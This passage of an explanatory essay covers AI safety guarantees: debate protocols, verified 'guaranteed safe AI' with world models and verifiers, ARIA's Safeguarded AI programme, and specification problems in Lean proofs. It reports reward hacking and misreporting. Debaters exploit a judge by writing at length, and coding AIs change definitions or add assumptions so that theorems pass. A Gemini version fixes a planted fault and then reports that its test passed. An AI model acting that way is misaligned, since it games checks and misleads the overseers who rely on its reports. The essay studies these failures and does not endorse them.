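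In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They got good results by limiting Bob to 150 words, but the limit also stops him from explaining subtle errors properly. Mathematics has definite answers, so the experiment doesn't show how debate would work on questions of judgement, where people would need it most.

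### What "in the limit" leaves out

The debate theorems are meant to contribute to an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such a guarantee can cover any system trained in the right way.

A guarantee that holds in the limit doesn't rule out any behavior in a system that people will actually use, unless it also gives a rate. If a system's chance of causing harm tends to zero as training continues, the system may still do anything for the first trillion steps. Suppose one system's chance of harm after t steps is 1/√t and another's is 1/log₁₀ t. Both are safe in the limit, but getting the chance down to one in a million takes a trillion steps for the first and 10^1,000,000 for the second, which is more than anyone could ever run.

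The theorem about prover-estimator debate does include explicit quantities, so we can see how far away its limit is. Take an argument with ten levels, in which each claim has ten subclaims and ρ is 4. To guarantee that Alice is right 95 per cent of the time:

- Alice must know the answers to her subclaims, and her argument must be stable, for all but about one question in 420 million.
- Neither debater may be able to gain more than about two billionths of a point by changing strategy, when a single round can be worth up to a point.
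- Bob may need about 10²⁹ calls to a copy of Alice, ignoring constant factors.

The complete argument has only 10¹⁰ steps at the lowest level, so checking all of them would take much less work than running the protocol. The protocol takes less work only for much larger arguments with very stable steps. These numbers come from a worst-case proof, and real debaters might do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

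A result about the limit of training can help people choose between training methods even without a useful convergence rate. If the best strategy in a game is to deceive the judge, more training will make the system better at deception. Developers can reject that game without knowing how fast the system would learn.

### Theorems whose premises don't hold

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 and built its programme around this kind of result. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote most of the debate papers. Resolution says that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It aims to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as possible,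 even if they never strictly hold. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for this and its other research, with about a third of the money depending on its hiring and its need for computing.

The obvious objection is that a theorem with false premises offers at best an analogy. Developers who have brought their training close to the assumptions of a debate theorem don't know whether it is close enough. It might have to be extremely close, since Levins's population model showed how badly a small error in the premises can mislead. Resolution acknowledges that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe equilibria.

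In an interview with Reed (2026), Irving makes the case for theory. AI companies already plan to have models help supervise other models, but all their evidence comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways. He expects the problem to change when systems surpass their supervisors, a situation that theory can represent directly, even if only in simplified form. A useful result might show that one family of algorithms works while another fails because of a particular obstacle, so companies would know which to develop further and which to abandon. Resolution also counts finding such obstacles as success, since this could give governments a reason to slow AI development.

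The history of debate partly supports this reply. The 2018 theorem assumed unlimited computing, experiments with people revealed a failure that this assumption had hidden, and later theorems came with protocols designed to avoid it. Researchers learned a lot from a theorem that didn't apply to any real system. But they were choosing what to study next, and a wrong choice would only have wasted their time. A developer deciding whether to release a powerful AI needs to know how much of the guarantee still holds when judges share a bias or training stops early. A theorem showing that the error rate rises only gradually with the judge's bias would probably help that developer more than a faster protocol that still assumes a reliable judge.

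## Verifying an AI's outputs against a model of the world

The theorems about debate help only if training produces debaters that play well. Some researchers want guarantees that don't depend on training. They propose that people act on a powerful AI's output only if it comes with a proof that the output is safe and a simple program has checked that proof.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

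Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such schemes, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Each has three parts:

- The *world model* predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world.
- The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

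Suppose an AI sets the valves in a chemical plant. The world model is a set of equations for the pressure in each tank, and the specification requires every pressure to stay below 10 bar for the next hour. The AI proposes valve settings, along with a proof that, according to the equations, they meet this requirement. If the verifier finds a mistake in the proof, the plant keeps to a safe default instead.

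This guarantee covers any AI, including one that nobody has built yet and one that is trying to blow up the plant. Unlike a proof from a network's weights, it doesn't require researchers to understand the AI's internal workings. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the verifier can reject every proposal that comes without a proof. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a verifier, only 300 lines long, that can check almost any mathematical proof. Once people have a good specification and a good way of checking proofs, they can reuse both for the next AI with little extra work.

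However, the proof applies to the equations rather than the plant itself. A tank could still burst if the equations are wrong or if 10 bar is too high a limit. The proof would also remain valid if the settings kept every tank below 10 bar but poured solvent into a river.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and one step per second, that minimum probability is about 92 per cent for a day and 55 per cent for a week. The proof doesn't provide ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience with the model.

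That experience may also be misleading once a powerful AI is choosing the outputs. If the model is wrong about only one plan in a million, engineers may never come across it, but an AI that searches billions of plans for the most profitable one might. The specification has the same weakness as a proxy reward. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning.

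"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody understands, and further up are models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. The top level has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Any output leads to disaster in some possible world, like the rigged environments used against AIXI, so such a specification can restrict only the outputs themselves, for example by requiring every number to be below 10.

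### A correct proof and a crash

A simple braking controller shows what can go wrong. A car is approaching a stationary obstacle at *v* metres per second, and its brakes slow it by *a* metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. The controller brakes as soon as the obstacle is *v*²/(2*a*) + 5 metres away, so in the model the car stops 5 metres short, whatever its speed. If *a* is 8 and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, it starts to brake 30 metres from the obstacle and travels 25 metres before stopping.

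The model leaves out rain. On a wet road, the deceleration a might be only 5 metres per second squared, and the car would then need 40 metres to stop. When it hits the obstacle after 30 metres, it is still moving at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour. Checking the proof could not have revealed the problem, because the proof contains no mistake.

The designers could repair the model by letting a take any value from 5 to 8. To keep its guarantee, the controller would then have to start braking at 45 metres instead of 30. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using sets of possibilities like this for anything too complicated to predict, including people. But if the set also has to cover ice, where a might be 1, the car must start braking at 205 metres even on a dry day. Vague hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism have a similar drawback.

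Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the world model's accuracy while the system runs, and switching to a backup controller if the model is inaccurate. This would help if the car had a rain sensor. If the car can detect a slippery road only by braking, it will detect it 30 metres from the obstacle, when even a perfect backup controller would need 40 metres to stop.

Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, had this problem with a small self-driving racing car that used LiDAR, a laser sensor, to measure its distance from the walls. They trained several neural networks to steer the car and verified them in a model of the track. On a real track, the car drove safely about 90 per cent of the time when all the reflective surfaces were covered, and crashed more often when they were uncovered. Reflected laser beams give false distances, which the car registers as gaps in its surroundings,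 according to *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023).

Once Ivanov and colleagues knew what was missing from their model, they could reproduce the unsafe behaviour in simulation by adding similar sensor faults. But they couldn't use the best methods they had to train a network that coped with the faults, so they had no safe controller to verify against the more accurate model.

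### Dickson's critique and the replies

Tegmark and Omohundro made the boldest claims for this approach. They wrote that people who want to be sure an AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably meet those requirements, on hardware that cannot run anything else. Drones and DNA synthesisers would also need a proof of safety to operate.

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal proofs would not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He objected that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80 per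 cent.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models needed for the most ambitious guarantees. He thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's initial state, and a team at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when it mapped about a millionth of a human brain. Society may be even harder to model. A chatbot's developers can't know who will eventually read its answers, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

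Even with a flawless proof about a machine, a buyer still has to check that their machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson thinks this would require continual physical inspections, which are impossible for someone who uses a chatbot over the internet.

Steve Omohundro replied that he and Max Tegmark don't expect to prove which DNA sequences are dangerous and had much more mundane goals in mind. A synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a regulator, and its chips could erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with the chips. He also pointed out that people can often prove a limit on a system's behaviour without simulating it. For example, the energy of a frictionless weight on a spring never changes, so we can calculate the farthest the weight can move without following its motion.

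Possible guarantees for a DNA synthesis machine range from modest to very ambitious:

| Guarantee | What the world model has to cover |
|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences with a regulator's signature | The machine's chips, software and tamper sensors |
| The machine never makes any pathogen on a given list | The machine, and which sequences count as versions of each pathogen |
| Nothing the machine makes will harm anyone | The machine, human biology, and what people do with the product |

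Omohundro's reply makes a good case for requiring signatures, but not for the promise that the machine will make nothing harmful. The regulator still has to judge which sequences are dangerous, and the theorem ensures only that the machine won't make a sequence without the regulator's signature. That would be valuable, since people can buy synthesis machines without such controls today. But it would offer little protection against an AI that can persuade the regulator to sign a dangerous sequence.

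Omohundro also cited bridges as evidence that engineers can model the physical world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give figures that support him. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. A critic answered that the rules of bridge design work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall, the critic said, could probably follow every rule and still build one that fell. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries and took this as a reason to prove more.

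Others objected that Dalrymple and colleagues accept limits on the probability of failure and never demanded the certainty Dickson was attacking. Dickson responded that such limits would have to be extremely low to be interesting. For example, a guarantee that a machine will make a deadly virus at most 1 per cent of the time would do little to stop someone who can keep trying.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can cause a catastrophe by careful planning only if it can predict the results of its plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But this does not seem to show that a good enough model for verification is possible. An AI could carry out a harmful plan with a model that covers just that plan, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might propose.

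Their other reply is more convincing. Every method of making AI safe depends on some beliefs about the world, and a formal world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and outside experts can challenge them. The car's designers never wrote in a test report that the road is always dry, but anyone who read a = 8 in the model could have asked about rain.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

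The British research funder ARIA has been putting these ideas into practice since 2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was David Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI's outputs through only if they met a specification in a world model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

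In November 2025 ARIA cancelled one of the programme's main parts, an £18 million grant for a non-profit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. ARIA moved the money to the programme's tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

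The programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI agents would write software with machine-checked proofs of its important security properties. Hardware and critical infrastructure such as power grids would follow as the tools improved. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

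The programme has some reason to expect this to work. About a decade ago, the US defence research agency DARPA funded formally verified software for real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and key components held up when expert attackers tried to break in. The work of proving software correct grew too quickly with the size of the system, but AI can now do much of it.

The grant's cancellation was clearly a response to faster AI progress, since the programme still wanted the abilities the grant would have funded. Faster progress also partly explains the turn towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple said the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and that people get feedback faster in information technology than elsewhere. But this change narrowed what the programme was trying to guarantee. A gatekeeper would have controlled what an AI could do in the world, whereas a verified firewall keeps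 out attackers, human or AI, but doesn't restrict the AI that wrote it. One supporter of guaranteed safe AI said he almost agreed that the approach isn't about AI at all, only about systems whose very powerful developers happen to be AIs.

The pivot doesn't show whether Dickson was right. Neither ARIA nor Ammann gives the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for it, and the programme dropped its plan for gatekeepers before anyone found out whether one would work. The new starting point fits his argument quite well, because a firewall's environment consists largely of messages in known formats, which are far easier to model than a patient or an economy. Ammann hopes to extend the tools to epidemics, ecosystems and the climate, but she notes that proofs there may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct.

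### Cheap proofs of the wrong statement

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They called writing the code and proving that it meets the specification "the two really hard steps". AI has since made both much easier. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls that writing a proof that a computer could check was extremely tedious until very recently. When OpenAI settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, it published an ordinary proof and a proof in Lean, the proof-checking program, on the same day.

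The following month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of them came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena still recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. Lean itself has also had a bug that could have let it accept a false theorem.

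Such bugs are rare, and programmers can fix them. A more persistent problem is that Lean can't check whether the formal statement being proved means what people intended. Suppose a specification requires a car to have less than one accident per million kilometres, and someone defines the accident rate as the number of accidents divided by the odometer reading. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero. A controller that disables the odometer from the start, leaving it at zero, therefore provably meets the specification, however often the car crashes.

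Levine imagines a similar failure in a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. The tool produces a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. For instance, the mathematician may need to know that one quantity never exceeds another, but get a proof that it never exceeds twice the other. Levine attributes this to a gap in how the tool's designers defined the behaviour they wanted, which a better proof-checker wouldn't fix.

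AI systems have already made changes of this kind. A mathematician who applied for a grant on Manifund, a funding website, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. A commenter on *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* has seen AI add assumptions for the same purpose. Researchers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate fault and asked it to write a test. The model corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test had passed. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens. But a developer who rewards an AI for every theorem that Lean accepts is using a proxy reward, and altering the theorem is an obvious way to increase it.

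Larger projects can have mismatches too. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. They also showed that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, because a translator has to resolve the ambiguities in the text. As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation. The mismatch also matters less for safety than for mathematics, because if the formal theorem is the one people need, they can rely on the Lean proof even if the written argument is different or wrong.

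Some computer scientists think this whole approach is misguided. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read it, criticise it and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's papers and name specification as one of three fatal weaknesses in automated proof. They are right that readers often notice when a theorem doesn't mean what its author thinks. But someone who installs a verified firewall doesn't need to understand why the proof works, as long as competent people have read the theorem's statement carefully.

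The mathematician on Manifund proposes that people write the definitions and theorems without AI assistance and that AI write most of the proofs. A program called Comparator would check that each proof establishes exactly the statement that people wrote. The files would also include some simple consequences of the definitions, to check that the definitions are right. For a safety theorem, it would be useful to check that at least one realistic system meets the premises and that a system known to be dangerous fails the specification. The second check would have exposed the odometer mistake.

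As the mathematician notes, this works best when statements are short compared with their proofs. Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state, and its proof fills more than a hundred pages. But a theorem about a power grid has to include a model of the grid, its generators, weather and customers, which may be longer than the proof. Ammann expects that as proving becomes easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so her programme is developing ways for people to examine these, for example by having AI search for hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

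Proofs that are easy to produce can also help with this. Two teams could write the same specification independently and ask an AI to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If it finds a case where they differ, at least one team has made a mistake or the requirement was ambiguous. The commenter who saw AI adding assumptions did something similar. He had already written his own formal version of a conjecture when someone else published an AI-assisted proof. A short additional proof connected the two, so he didn't have to trust the AI's version of the statement. But independent teams can still overlook the same thing. Two teams modelling the racing car's track might both have forgotten about reflective surfaces, and proving their models equivalent would not have prevented the crash.
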